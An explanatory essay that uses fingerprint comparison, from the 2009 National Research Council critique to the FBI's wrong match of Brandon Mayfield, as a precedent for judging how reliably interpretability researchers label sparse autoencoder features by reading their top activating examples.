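# Fingerprint comparison as a precedent for judging AI interpretability claims by eye

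## What do fingerprint examiners and interpretability researchers judge by eye?

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from an unknown person, usually left at a crime scene, with a known person's print to decide whether the same finger made both. Courts have accepted such evidence for about a century, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges, lists it among the comparison techniques most likely to arise in federal cases over the next decade. Computers can search a database for candidates, but a trained person still looks at the two images and decides whether they match.

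Interpretability, a younger field, studies the inside of AI systems. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines their settings, so even the developers do not know beforehand what the internal parts do. To find out, researchers often choose one part, collect the inputs it responds to most strongly, read them, and name what they have in common. As in fingerprint comparison, this requires looking at examples and making a judgment, though a language model (a network that produces text) now often does this instead of a person.

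### How examiners compare prints

Raised ridges cover the skin of the fingertips. A finger that touches a glass or a door frame leaves traces of salts and proteins in the pattern of its ridges. This mark is called a latent print. Latent prints are accidental and often partial or smudged. An exemplar is a clear print that the police take from a known person, with ink on a card or with an electronic scanner.

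NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), written by a working group of examiners, statisticians, psychologists and lawyers, sorts the visible detail in a fingerprint into three levels. The first is the general flow of the ridges, which form a loop, a whorl or an arch. Many people share each of these patterns, so a shared pattern is only weak evidence that two prints came from the same finger, though a difference can rule a finger out. The second level is the path of individual ridges, where examiners look for minutiae, such as a point where a ridge stops (a ridge ending) or forks in two (a bifurcation), or a ridge so short that it is only a dot. The third level is the shape of the ridge edges and the position of the pores.

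Examiners work through four steps: Analysis, Comparison, Evaluation and Verification (ACE-V). In Analysis, the examiner studies the latent print alone, notes how much detail survives and how pressure or the surface has distorted it, and decides whether it is good enough to compare. If it is not, the work stops. The examiner also analyses the exemplar separately. In Comparison, the examiner puts the two prints side by side and looks in the exemplar for a small, distinctive group of details from the latent print. If the group is there, the examiner checks the minutiae around it; if not, the examiner may try another group. In Evaluation, the examiner weighs the agreements and disagreements and concludes that the same finger made both prints (an identification, or "individualization" in some studies), that it did not (an exclusion), or that the prints do not hold enough information to decide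 ("inconclusive"). In Verification, a second examiner checks the result.

Two prints from one finger never agree perfectly, because skin stretches and pressure varies. The examiner therefore has to decide which differences to accept and how much agreement is enough. According to NIST, some examiners require a set number of relatively rare matching details, such as eight or twelve, while others use no number at all. Some exclude a finger on a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount such differences if there are many similarities. In some laboratories, but not all, the second examiner, who carries out the Verification step of ACE-V, knows the first one's conclusion. ACE-V specifies the order of the judgements but leaves the standard for each to the examiner. Examiners may have to make very fine distinctions, as in a 1995 test between laboratories that used a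 latent print and two closely similar exemplars from identical twins, one of whom had left the print.

### How researchers find a feature and label it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each of the model's many layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single unit, or position in this list, often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. One leading hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across many numbers at once.

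The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, much smaller network which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to one of the AI company Anthropic's models works in two steps. Write x for the list of activations at one token. The first step, encoding, computes how active each feature i is:

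f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights as long as x, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b_i is a constant. Taking the maximum with zero switches the feature off whenever the sum is negative. The second step, reconstruction, tries to rebuild x from the features alone:

x′ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

Each d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i, c is a constant list, and F is the number of features. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great deal of text:

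‖x − x′‖² + λ (f_1(x) ‖d_1‖ + … + f_F(x) ‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength. This penalty keeps most features off most of the time.

In a toy example with two activations and three features, let x = (1.8, 2.4) and c = (0, 0). Feature 1 has weights (1, −1) and constant 0, which gives −0.6, so it is off. Feature 2 has weights (−1, 1) and constant −1, which gives −0.4, so it is also off. Feature 3 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant 0, which gives 3, so it is on. If its direction is also (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), so this one active feature reproduces both activations exactly.

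Real cases are larger and less exact. The biggest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features leave out some of what the model computes.

Training gives a feature a number and a direction but doesn't specify what the feature means. Someone has to name it by reading texts that activate it, called its activating examples. For feature 31164353 of the large SAE, the researchers ranked texts by how strongly they activated the feature and drew their examples from the top 20. The examples were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers labeled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

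An invented feature shows how the reading goes. Suppose these are its strongest examples:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Fog held our flight for four hours | 9.1 |
| The 8:15 to Leeds is running late again | 8.7 |
| Snow has closed the runway and we are all sleeping in the terminal | 8.2 |
| The ferry never came, so we missed the wedding | 7.9 |

The first four texts fit the label "people fed up with waiting" as well as "transport delays", but they give readers no reason to prefer it. Most readers would write "transport delays" and move on to the next feature. Two texts from further down the ranking have activations that fit only "people fed up with waiting". "The parcel is three weeks late and I have given up asking" has an activation of 3.1, although nobody in it is travelling, while the activation is zero for "Trains out of Milan face delays until Friday", which is only about transport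 delays.

The label is thus a guess that fits the examples shown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. It places reading the strongest examples in the second stage, as a way to form hypotheses. Templeton and colleagues likewise write that the examples behind their own labels suggest an interpretation, and that two things must still be shown: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match.

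The word "feature" can cause confusion because researchers use it differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Templeton and colleagues use the word for every unit of the SAE, before anyone has tested either property. Discussing whether labels are right requires this looser sense.

Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so researchers often have a language model write each label from some of the feature's examples. An automated interpretability score then measures how well a model can use the label to predict where the feature is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model reads new passages, answers yes or no for each, and is scored on the share it gets right.

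### Circuits and interventions

A feature label describes one part of a model. A circuit is a set of connected components that are supposed to carry out a task together. Barez and colleagues recount one of the best-understood examples, a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a small model predicts C. One component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, another component locates the position holding that information, and the model predicts the token there, which is C.

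Researchers check such an account by changing an internal value and observing the output. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. Patching replaces a component's value with the one it had in a run on a different input. The circuit is necessary for the behaviour if ablating it spoils the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers patch everything outside it with values from a run on an altered input. Researchers can measure these effects, but they rely on judgement when they trim a graph with many nodes to a readable size and describe what each remaining part does.

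### What counts as an error

To find out how often a judge is wrong, a tester needs cases with known answers. For fingerprints, these are pairs of prints collected under controlled conditions. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) calls a pair mated if both prints come from the same finger and nonmated if they come from different fingers. An identification on a nonmated pair is a false positive, and an exclusion on a mated pair is a false negative.

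We can count errors for feature labels in the same way. The judge's "yes" means that a text fits the label, and the known answer is whether the feature is active on that text. A false positive is a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, like the one about Milan. A false negative is a text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, like the one about the parcel. The counts below are invented.

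| | Mated pair, or feature active | Nonmated pair, or feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers yes (identification, or text fits label) | 180 true positives | 4 false positives |
| Judge answers no (exclusion, or text does not fit) | 20 false negatives | 196 true negatives |

The false positive rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%, and the false negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The chance that a particular "yes" is wrong depends on the mix of cases as well as these rates. In the table, 4 of the 184 "yes" answers are wrong, about 2%. If the same judge saw 2,000 nonmated pairs instead of 200, there would be 40 false positives and 180 true positives, so nearly one "yes" in five would be wrong. The mix matters a good deal for features because most of them are inactive on almost all text.

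The table has no place for "inconclusive" answers. Ulery and colleagues do not count them as errors, because a tester can know which finger made a print but has no such standard for whether the print held enough information to decide. Including these answers in the total still changes the false positive rate. If the examiner had also answered "inconclusive" on another 200 nonmated pairs, the rate would be 2% of the decisions reached but 1% of all pairs shown.

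Agreement differs from accuracy and comes in two kinds. Repeatability is how often one judge gives the same answer to the same case twice, and reproducibility is how often two judges give the same answer. If an examiner looks again at 100 pairs of prints some months later and repeats 90 of the earlier decisions, the repeatability is 90%. If a colleague makes the same decision as the examiner on 85 of the pairs, the reproducibility is 85%. Some agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Two people who share a mistaken habit, such as misreading smudged ridges or naming features after their most vivid examples, can also agree every time.

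### From likeness to cause

A fingerprint examiner sees that two ridge patterns agree and concludes that one finger made both. An interpretability researcher looks at the twenty texts that activate a feature most strongly, sees that they are alike, and concludes that the feature represents what they share. Both see the likeness but have to infer its cause, because nobody watched the finger leave the print and the texts do not show what the model uses the feature for.

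NIST points out that a judgement isn't wrong just because it is subjective, and gives the example of telling a heavy book from a light one by hand, which most people can do. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defend judging by eye more strongly. They argue that a young science has few trustworthy measurements, and that some patterns, like the cells seen through the first microscopes, are too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" this way. Their argument best supports the claim that some structure is there. The label "transport delays" is a further claim about what that structure is, and in the invented case above, the pattern was real but the label was wrong.

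Judgments made by eye can be checked by measuring how often they are right. Nobody had done this on a large scale for fingerprints when the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) objected that following the steps of ACE-V does not show that the results are reliable.

Applying that objection to interpretability is an argument by analogy. Both practices rely on the same form of inference, which is a reason to ask the same question of each. When a trained person, or a model in that person's place, looks at a set of examples and names the hidden cause, what shows that the answer is usually right? Error rates from one practice do not transfer to the other, however, and researchers can intervene on a model, which examiners cannot do with a past touch. No published work appears to compare interpretability with fingerprint examination. The closest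 is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which likens the field to brain imaging.

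## Why was fingerprint comparison trusted, and what did the 2009 report object to?

For most of the twentieth century, few people in American courtrooms asked how often fingerprint examiners were wrong. Examiners had reasons for their confidence, some of them good, but none was based on measured accuracy.

### A century of use

In 1911, an Illinois court became the first in the US to approve fingerprint evidence in a criminal case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Toward a More Critical Application of Daubert in Criminal Cases* (2012), written by a lawyer then arguing a fingerprint appeal, the judges relied on an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry. That entry relied on Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first classified the points where ridges end or fork. Two other early courts cited a Mark Twain novel in which a lawyer wins a murder trial with a fingerprint. Later judges cited the earlier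 ones, and in 2001 a federal appeals court still cited "100 years of successful use" in criminal trials.

New examiners learned from experienced ones. An apprenticeship at the FBI laboratory typically lasted two years, but the National Research Council found that some agencies only sent recruits on a one- or two-week course. Examiners believed that people learn to see the detail in a poor print only by looking at prints again and again.

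They also believed that no two fingers have the same ridges. The FBI assembled its evidence for this when Byron Mitchell, a robbery defendant, challenged its fingerprint testimony. Judge Becker (2004), in *United States of America v. Byron Mitchell*, describes research on how ridges form in the womb, comparisons showing that identical twins have different prints, and a survey of 53 law enforcement agencies in the US, Canada and Britain. Together the agencies had examined the prints of nearly 70 million people, and none had ever found two people with the same fingerprint.

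Few mistakes had come to light. Simon Cole, a scholar of the fingerprint profession who testified for Mitchell, offered an explanation other than accuracy. He said that examiners had a norm against disagreeing in public, and that they blamed any wrong match that surfaced on an incompetent or dishonest colleague. The prosecution answered with an examiner who had testified against another examiner's match in a British case. By 2005 Cole had documented 22 wrong matches in the public record, a small number for a century of casework.

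Some examiners went further and claimed that the method itself, ACE-V, had an error rate of zero. They argued that it always gives the right answer when a well-trained person follows it correctly, so any wrong answer must come from a failure to follow it. David Stoney, a forensic scientist who testified for Mitchell, objected that this claim can't be tested because no result could contradict it.

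The public shared the examiners' confidence. In a survey that Mitchell's lawyers put before the court, 93% of jurors agreed that fingerprint identification is a science. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) asked 322 Americans eligible for jury service whether a century of scientific tests had repeatedly shown that everyone has a unique set of fingerprints. More than four out of five said yes, but Koehler says that scientific tests have not shown this.

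### Daubert and the error rate

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony from the jury. It suggested that they consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended this approach to experts whose skill is practical rather than scientific, so it applied to fingerprint examiners even if they called their work a craft.

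Mitchell's challenge led to a five-day hearing. The FBI had matched two latent prints from the car, one on the gear lever and one on a door handle, to his thumbs. To show that such matches are reliable, its experts had a computer make 2.5 billion comparisons among 50,000 full prints. Each print matched itself far better than it matched any other, and the experts estimated the chance of a print matching anyone else's in the world at about 1 in 10^86. They then cropped each print to about a fifth of its area, to imitate a latent print, and estimated the chance at about 1 in 10^16.

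Stoney pointed out that the computer had matched each image with itself. The experiment compared an image's similarity to itself with its similarity to prints of other fingers. In a real case the examiner never has the same image twice, so the relevant gap is between the similarity of two separate prints of one finger and the similarity of prints from different fingers. As an invented example, an image might score 100 against itself and at most 20 against any other finger, a gap of at least 80 points. If a smudged second print of the same finger scored only 22, the relevant gap could be as small as 2 points. Cutting the prints down did not solve the problem, because each fragment was still a perfect copy of part of the original, with no smudging or stretching.

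The FBI's survey also asked the agencies to search for Mitchell's latent prints in their own databases and to compare them by eye with his exemplars. About two thirds of the agencies did this comparison, and over three quarters of those matched both prints to him. The rest matched one print or neither. The FBI then asked those agencies again, in some cases with annotated enlargements. Some agreed that there was a match, and others gave explanations, such as poor photographs or an inexperienced examiner. No agency matched the prints to any other finger.

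Becker and his colleagues on the appeals court upheld the use of the testimony. They accepted that nobody had precisely quantified the error rate but concluded that it was very low, because few false positives had come to light despite a strong incentive to find them, the survey had produced none, and the computer experiment also suggested a low rate. These are weak grounds. Becker himself had written earlier in the opinion that the simulated latent prints were too unlike real ones for the experiment to give the government significant support. He calculated that the survey amounted to about 1.4 billion comparisons without a false positive (two latent prints against the ten fingers of 70 million people), but computers did nearly all of them. The human examiners looked only at Mitchell's card, which the FBI already believed to be the right one, so the only nonmated pairs they could have wrongly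 matched involved his other fingers.

Mitchell's lawyers did have proficiency test results showing that some examiners had declared false matches. Becker called this troubling but took it as evidence only about those examiners' competence. The zero-error claim relies on the same distinction between the method and the people who use it. He did find that the FBI's lack of fixed standards did not favour admitting the evidence. He also found that the trial judge should not have told the jury as settled fact that even small areas of ridged skin are unique, but held that this mistake had not affected the verdict. The court issued its opinion on April 29, 2004, a week before the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, because of a fingerprint match that proved to be wrong.

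In *United States v. Llera Plaza* (2002), Judge Louis Pollak of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania at first let examiners describe similarities between prints to the jury but not declare a match. He found the evidence about ACE-V's error rate unpersuasive "one way or another", and he found that examiners had no uniformly accepted standards for the Evaluation step, where they decide whether two prints match. About two months later he reversed himself and allowed the full testimony.

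Most other challenges failed too, and the National Research Council was unimpressed by the courts' reasons. In a 2001 case, an FBI expert had testified that the error rate was "essentially zero", while conceding a small margin for differences between examiners. Two years later, another appeals court repeated the figure without the concession and treated it as the known error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. Some courts held that a hundred years of trials had tested fingerprinting. But trials are a poor test, because a verdict doesn't establish who left the print and many defence lawyers lacked the money or knowledge to mount a serious challenge. In 2007, however, a Maryland judge excluded a fingerprint match from a case that could have led to the death penalty. The Justice Department's research arm had doubts as well. In March 2000, a month after a jury convicted Mitchell, it invited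 proposals for studies to validate fingerprint comparison.

### The committee's objections

Congress asked for a wider review. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) recount in *Science, evidence, law, and justice* that the National Academy of Sciences convened a committee of scientists, statisticians and lawyers to carry it out in 2007, and that leaders in forensic science had urged the Academy to do so. Bloomberg Law reports that one of the committee's two chairs, the federal judge Harry Edwards, later said he had begun with no scepticism about forensic science and had been "surprisingly mistaken". The National Research Council published the committee's report in 2009. The report covers many kinds of evidence and raises several separate objections to fingerprint comparison.

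ACE-V prescribes no particular measurements or set tests, and examiners who follow it have to make subjective assessments throughout. Two examiners can therefore follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions. The committee cited research by the psychologist Itiel Dror in which experienced examiners did not always agree even with their own earlier decisions.

American examiners deliberately keep the threshold for a match subjective. They argue that a fixed number of matching minutiae would ignore other useful detail, such as creases, scars and the lengths of ridges. They also argue that a count would be less objective than it looks, because someone still has to decide whether a blurred mark is a minutia. The committee agreed that a simple count is not enough, but rejected having no criterion as the alternative. It thought researchers could probably develop better criteria, which examiners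 would need most for smudged or partial prints and for people whose prints are unusually alike.

Examiners did not have to record which features had led them to a conclusion, so it was hard for anyone else to reconstruct a comparison or find where it had gone wrong. Under ACE-V, examiners are supposed to study the latent print before looking at the exemplar, but without a record nobody can tell whether an examiner saw a detail in the latent print from the start or noticed it only after seeing it in the exemplar. At Mitchell's trial, the FBI's exhibits marked nine matching minutiae, although its examiners said they had found more.

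Two prints can differ because different fingers made them, or because the same finger made both and something distorted one. The committee repeated a criticism by Justice Department inspectors that examiners can too easily choose distortion to save a match. It wanted research that could support or refute such explanations, which came from common sense or from what older examiners had told younger ones. Until someone measures how much stretching and smearing can alter a print, no single difference has to count against a match. Similarly, a researcher who has named a feature after reading twenty texts can dismiss a twenty-first that does not fit as noise.

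Because of these gaps, the committee would not accept that following ACE-V shows a result to be reliable. The steps describe what examiners do but don't measure how often they are right. Lyn and Ralph Haber, whose 2008 review the committee cited, had looked for evidence that the method is valid and found none. They added that nobody could test it at that time, because the profession had never agreed on one protocol or put its standards into numbers. Becker had run into the same difficulty, and argued that an examiner can at least say how much detail a particular match required, so that others can look for false matches with as much detail or more. The Habers have the stronger argument about the written procedure, which rules out very little because it leaves every threshold open. However, a tester can still count an examiner's wrong answers without knowing what threshold the examiner used.

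The committee dismissed the zero-error claim because the method consists of people making judgements, so its performance cannot be separated from theirs. The claim is also harmful, because a laboratory that blames every mistake on an individual has no reason to improve the method.

### Unique fingers and ambiguous prints

Examiners had often treated the uniqueness of fingerprints as proof that their comparisons were reliable. The National Research Council accepted that some scientific evidence supports uniqueness, and that identification would be impossible if prints were not unique. But it denied that uniqueness shows anyone can reliably tell whether two prints came from the same finger.

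Examiners compare prints, which hold only part of a finger's detail. Becker puts the number of minutiae in a full print at roughly 75 to 175, and witnesses told his court that a typical latent print covers about a fifth of a full print's area. Such a latent print would contain about 15 to 35 minutiae if they were evenly spread and none were smudged. If only eight were readable, two people's fingers might match on those eight, once the examiner allowed for some stretching, even if they differed in a hundred other places. The latent print would then fit both fingers, even though each finger is unique.

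Since even two prints of one finger differ, say that the examiner declares a match when the agreement reaches some level t. Then two quantities matter:

false positive rate = the share of different-finger pairs whose agreement reaches t

missed matches = the share of same-finger pairs whose agreement falls short of t

To calculate the first, researchers would have to know how much prints vary from finger to finger, and to calculate the second, how much prints of the same finger vary from touch to touch. The committee wrote that nobody had properly measured either kind of variation. Neither number can be calculated from the uniqueness of fingerprints, which means only that no two fingers have the same complete ridge pattern.

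The "transport delays" label failed in the same way: the feature responded to something definite, and the reader still named the wrong thing.

### The contrast with DNA

The committee used DNA analysis as a model of how to do better. Analysts at the time generally compared the same 13 places in the genome in every case, which scientists had chosen so that two people would very rarely match on all of them. Researchers had also measured how common the variants at these places are in different populations, so an analyst could calculate how likely a coincidental match was. For example, if the variants at each place occurred in one person in ten, and the places varied independently, the chance that an unrelated person would match on all 13 would be (1/10)^13, or one in ten trillion.

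A fingerprint examiner cannot do this calculation. Examiners can't choose which details to compare until they have seen the two prints, because a detail that was decisive in the last case may not exist on this finger or may not have survived in this latent print. A small change in the distance between two minutiae may mean that the prints came from different fingers, or only that one finger was pressed harder. For these reasons nobody had developed population statistics for fingerprints, though the committee thought that more research towards them was feasible. In the meantime the profession discouraged examiners from giving a probability in court. An examiner who testified to a match was telling the jury that the prints could not have come from two different people.

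The committee acknowledged that DNA analysis can also produce errors. A laboratory can contaminate a sample or wrongly declare that two different profiles match, and such mistakes may be considerably more likely than two people's profiles matching by chance. For fingerprint comparison, nobody could calculate an error rate from known frequencies, and in 2009 no large study had measured one by counting mistakes. The error rate was therefore unknown, which does not show that examiners were often wrong.

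### The reply from experience

The National Research Council's 2009 report called fingerprint comparison a valuable tool for identifying the guilty and clearing the innocent. The committee found it plausible that a careful comparison can accurately tell whether two prints have a common source, because ridges hold so much detail. It noted that ruling a finger out can be straightforward, and that even software, which it considered less capable than a human examiner, did well with the clear prints on police cards. But it objected to the certainty of examiners' testimony and to the lack of evidence for that certainty. It gave no error rate of its own because it had no good data for estimating one.

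The profession quickly gave up the zero-error claim. Bloomberg Law reports that in February 2009 the president of the International Association for Identification, a professional body for examiners, advised members not to claim infallibility in court. In August a working group that sets guidelines for fingerprint examination acknowledged that errors occur and that a zero error rate is not scientifically plausible. In 2012 the same group changed its definition of a match so that it no longer included the idea that an examiner can exclude everyone else in the world.

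Examiners continued to appeal to experience, their best argument, after the report. They had told the committee that a long apprenticeship gives a person a sense of how rare each feature is, how often it appears on different parts of the hand, how far skin can distort it, and how much detail two different fingers could share. They believed that a trained examiner knows all of this, though no written standard fully captures it. When a panel of presidential advisers criticised forensic methods again in 2016, the Midwestern Association of Forensic Scientists replied, as Koehler recounts, that examiners' experience and daily observation are part of a scientific measure of reliability.

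Part of this is persuasive. Somebody who looks at thousands of prints will learn which ridge patterns are common and which are rare, even without knowing whose prints they are. The committee did not dismiss this knowledge, but it asked for research on how well different ridge formations distinguish one person from another. That research would give examiners' intuitions a solid basis and help train new examiners.

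But an examiner can know that a feature is rare without knowing how often their own matches are wrong. Learning that requires feedback, and casework provides very little. A conviction is not independent evidence that the match was right, because the fingerprint may be what convinced the jury. The federal judge Jed Rakoff illustrated this with a caricature, repeated by Albright and colleagues, of an expert witness who claims an error rate of zero because the defendant was convicted in every case where he testified.

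A clean record proves little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an examiner declares 1,000 matches in a career, that 1% of them (ten) are wrong, and that each false match has a 5% chance of ever being discovered, perhaps through an alibi or a DNA test. The chance that none of the ten is discovered is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Most examiners with this record would therefore retire believing that they had never made a false match. The same reasoning weakens Becker's argument from the small number of known errors. Edwards made the point more bluntly in a television interview that Koehler quotes, saying that a practice that is wrong does not get better with many years of use.

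Training can supply the missing feedback if trainees work on prints whose source the instructor knows. But nobody audited what unaccredited agencies taught, and the law professor Jennifer Mnookin, whom the committee quoted at length, observed that difficult proficiency tests were scarce. The committee saw no evident reason why researchers could not do better. It proposed giving practising examiners a standard set of realistic prints, some easy and some hard, to see how far their conclusions agreed. It wrote that such studies could begin at once, before anyone had explained how examiners reach their decisions.

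## How did several examiners agree on a wrong match?

In the spring of 2004, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all wrongly matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack in Madrid to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. The fullest account of the mistake is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Its investigators interviewed about 70 people and consulted three outside fingerprint examiners. They also had the fingerprints of the man who left the print, which reviewers of a wrong match often lack, so they could check the FBI's comparison one detail at a time.

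### From a plastic bag to an arrest

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The same day, Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations, with a blue plastic bag of detonators inside. The bag had many prints on it, but the police thought only two were good enough to use. They sent digital images to the FBI through Interpol.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven minutiae on one of the two latent prints so that a computer could search for similar prints in FBI databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of the closest candidates, and on March 16 Green began comparing them with the latent print by eye. He decided that the fourth of 20 candidates on one list was the source and, as was usual, did not compare the rest of that list. The candidate print came from Mayfield's left index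 finger. Police had taken it in 1985 after an arrest that led to no conviction.

John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match. Michael Wieners, who headed one of the units, also looked at it and agreed, although the upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go". On March 19 FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock, and they later searched his home and office in secret. They found nothing tying him to the bombing and no record of recent foreign travel, and began to suspect that he had touched the bag in the United States before somebody took it to Spain.

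On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's reasoning, and the Spanish examiners agreed to look again. They had not reported back when journalists began asking about an American suspect. Fearing that Mayfield would flee, the FBI arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court needs and may not otherwise get.

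Mayfield said the print was not his. The judge ordered an outside review, and Mayfield's lawyers picked Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from three names the FBI laboratory had recommended. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. He had found 16 matching minutiae, though he called the comparison "quite difficult". That same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints they had on file from an immigration violation. The judge let Mayfield go home the next day, and on May 24 the FBI withdrew its match.

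Even then the laboratory did not accept that the print was Daoud's. Some of its examiners were convinced it was, some still thought it was Mayfield's, and others thought each man had left part of it. Four examiners with a combined 93 years of experience worked through the night and declared the print useless for identification. According to Wieners, one reason was that the examiner who made the decision could "make it work" with both men. The FBI formally attributed the print to Daoud only after another examination in June.

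### A search that finds lookalikes

Ten of the details that Green used to match the latent print to Mayfield also helped other FBI examiners match it to Daoud. They lay in roughly the same positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare this is. No published example of lookalike prints had more than eight or nine matching minutiae, even when the images had been cropped to hide the differences. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight.

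A coincidence that is very rare between two given fingers can still be likely in a large database:

expected near-matches = number of prints × chance of a near-match

A near-match is a different person's print that is close enough to mislead a good examiner. Nobody has measured the chance of one, so I will use an invented figure of one in 100 million per finger. When detectives find a suspect by other means, the examiner compares the latent print with ten fingers, and the expected number of near-matches is one in ten million. A search of 47 million people covers about 470 million fingers, so the expected number is 4.7. If near-matches occur independently, the chance that the database holds at least one is 1 − e^(−4.7), or about 99%.

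The result depends heavily on the invented figure. If that figure were one in ten billion, the expected number would be only 0.047. The chance is higher for a small or blurred latent print than for a clear one.

The computer then shows the examiner the closest candidates. If the true source is in the database, that person should be among them. Daoud was not in the FBI's database, so every candidate was wrong, and Green could not have known this from the list. In Mayfield's case, searching so many records produced the lookalike, although Judge Becker had treated such searches as evidence that false matches are rare.

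Ken Smith, an examiner, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong matches, and that all but one began with a computer search. This fits the arithmetic, but it would be stronger evidence if he had known what share of all matches began that way.

### Reading the latent print backward

Green charted 15 minutiae that the latent print and Mayfield's finger seemed to share. With Daoud's prints, the Inspector General could check each one.

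| What Daoud's finger showed at that place | Number of the 15 details |
|---|---|
| A detail of the type Green had recorded | 3 |
| A detail of a different type, such as a fork where he had recorded a ridge ending | 7 |
| No such detail | 5 |

The last five points had no counterpart in the finger that made the print. They were in blurred or ambiguous places, and two were at the print's outer edge, where a ridge can seem to end only because the print ends there. None was among the seven minutiae Green had marked for the computer. The Inspector General concluded that the ten real resemblances led Green to expect more, and that he then saw in the blurred places the details that Mayfield's clear exemplar showed there.

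The seven marks are the best evidence for this, because Green made them before he had seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed five of them. He turned three forks into ridge endings and one ridge ending into a fork, and he moved another ridge ending down by one ridge. Every change brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's. Comparison with Daoud's finger showed that four of the five original marks had been correct.

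ACE-V puts Analysis of the latent print before Comparison partly to prevent this. But Green told investigators that he routinely ignored his computer marks when he compared prints, to look afresh. FBI rules did not forbid this, or require him to write down what he had seen beforehand.

He and Wieners also relied on pores, tiny dots and the shapes of ridge edges. None of these details corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but it appeared in only one of Mayfield's known prints and was missing from another that the Army had taken of the same finger on the same day. Many similar specks elsewhere in the latent print did not fit Mayfield, and the examiners seem to have put those down to ordinary variation. Interpol's guidance on fingerprint comparison suggests asking whether the examiner would have counted a blurred spot against the match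 if it had disagreed with the exemplar.

Under FBI rules, a single unexplained difference rules out a match, so the larger differences needed explanations. Green decided that the upper left part of the latent print came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, but the ridges continued smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. Green had approved the description of his match as a "100% identification", but the Inspector General thought the explanations for the other differences, though each plausible, were too many to accept together. To illustrate with invented numbers, an examiner who is 90% sure of each of six independent explanations should be only 53% sure (0.9^6) that all six are right.

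Spain and several other countries required 12 matching minutiae. Dusty Clark, one of the Inspector General's consultants, argued that such a rule, properly applied, would have prevented the error because 12 good matches did not exist. Another consultant, John Vanderkolk, blamed the FBI examiners for focusing too much on counting points and too little on the paths of the ridges between them. The Inspector General doubted that either standard would have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. For the 12-point rule, this seems right, since Green believed he had found 15 matching minutiae. A minimum count only protects against error if the examiner counts the details before seeing the exemplar.

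### Checkers who knew the answer

When Massey began his verification, he knew that Green had already declared a match. This was normal at the FBI. After the error, the laboratory convened a panel of seven outside experts, some of whom said that this knowledge had "tainted" the verification.

The Inspector General was more cautious. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so investigators could not tell how he had reached his conclusion. Most of what they did learn was to his credit. He had waited for Mayfield's original ink prints before deciding, he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and several colleagues said that he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him. Wieners, however, admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review, but he had not been the official verifier and had not done a complete examination at that stage.

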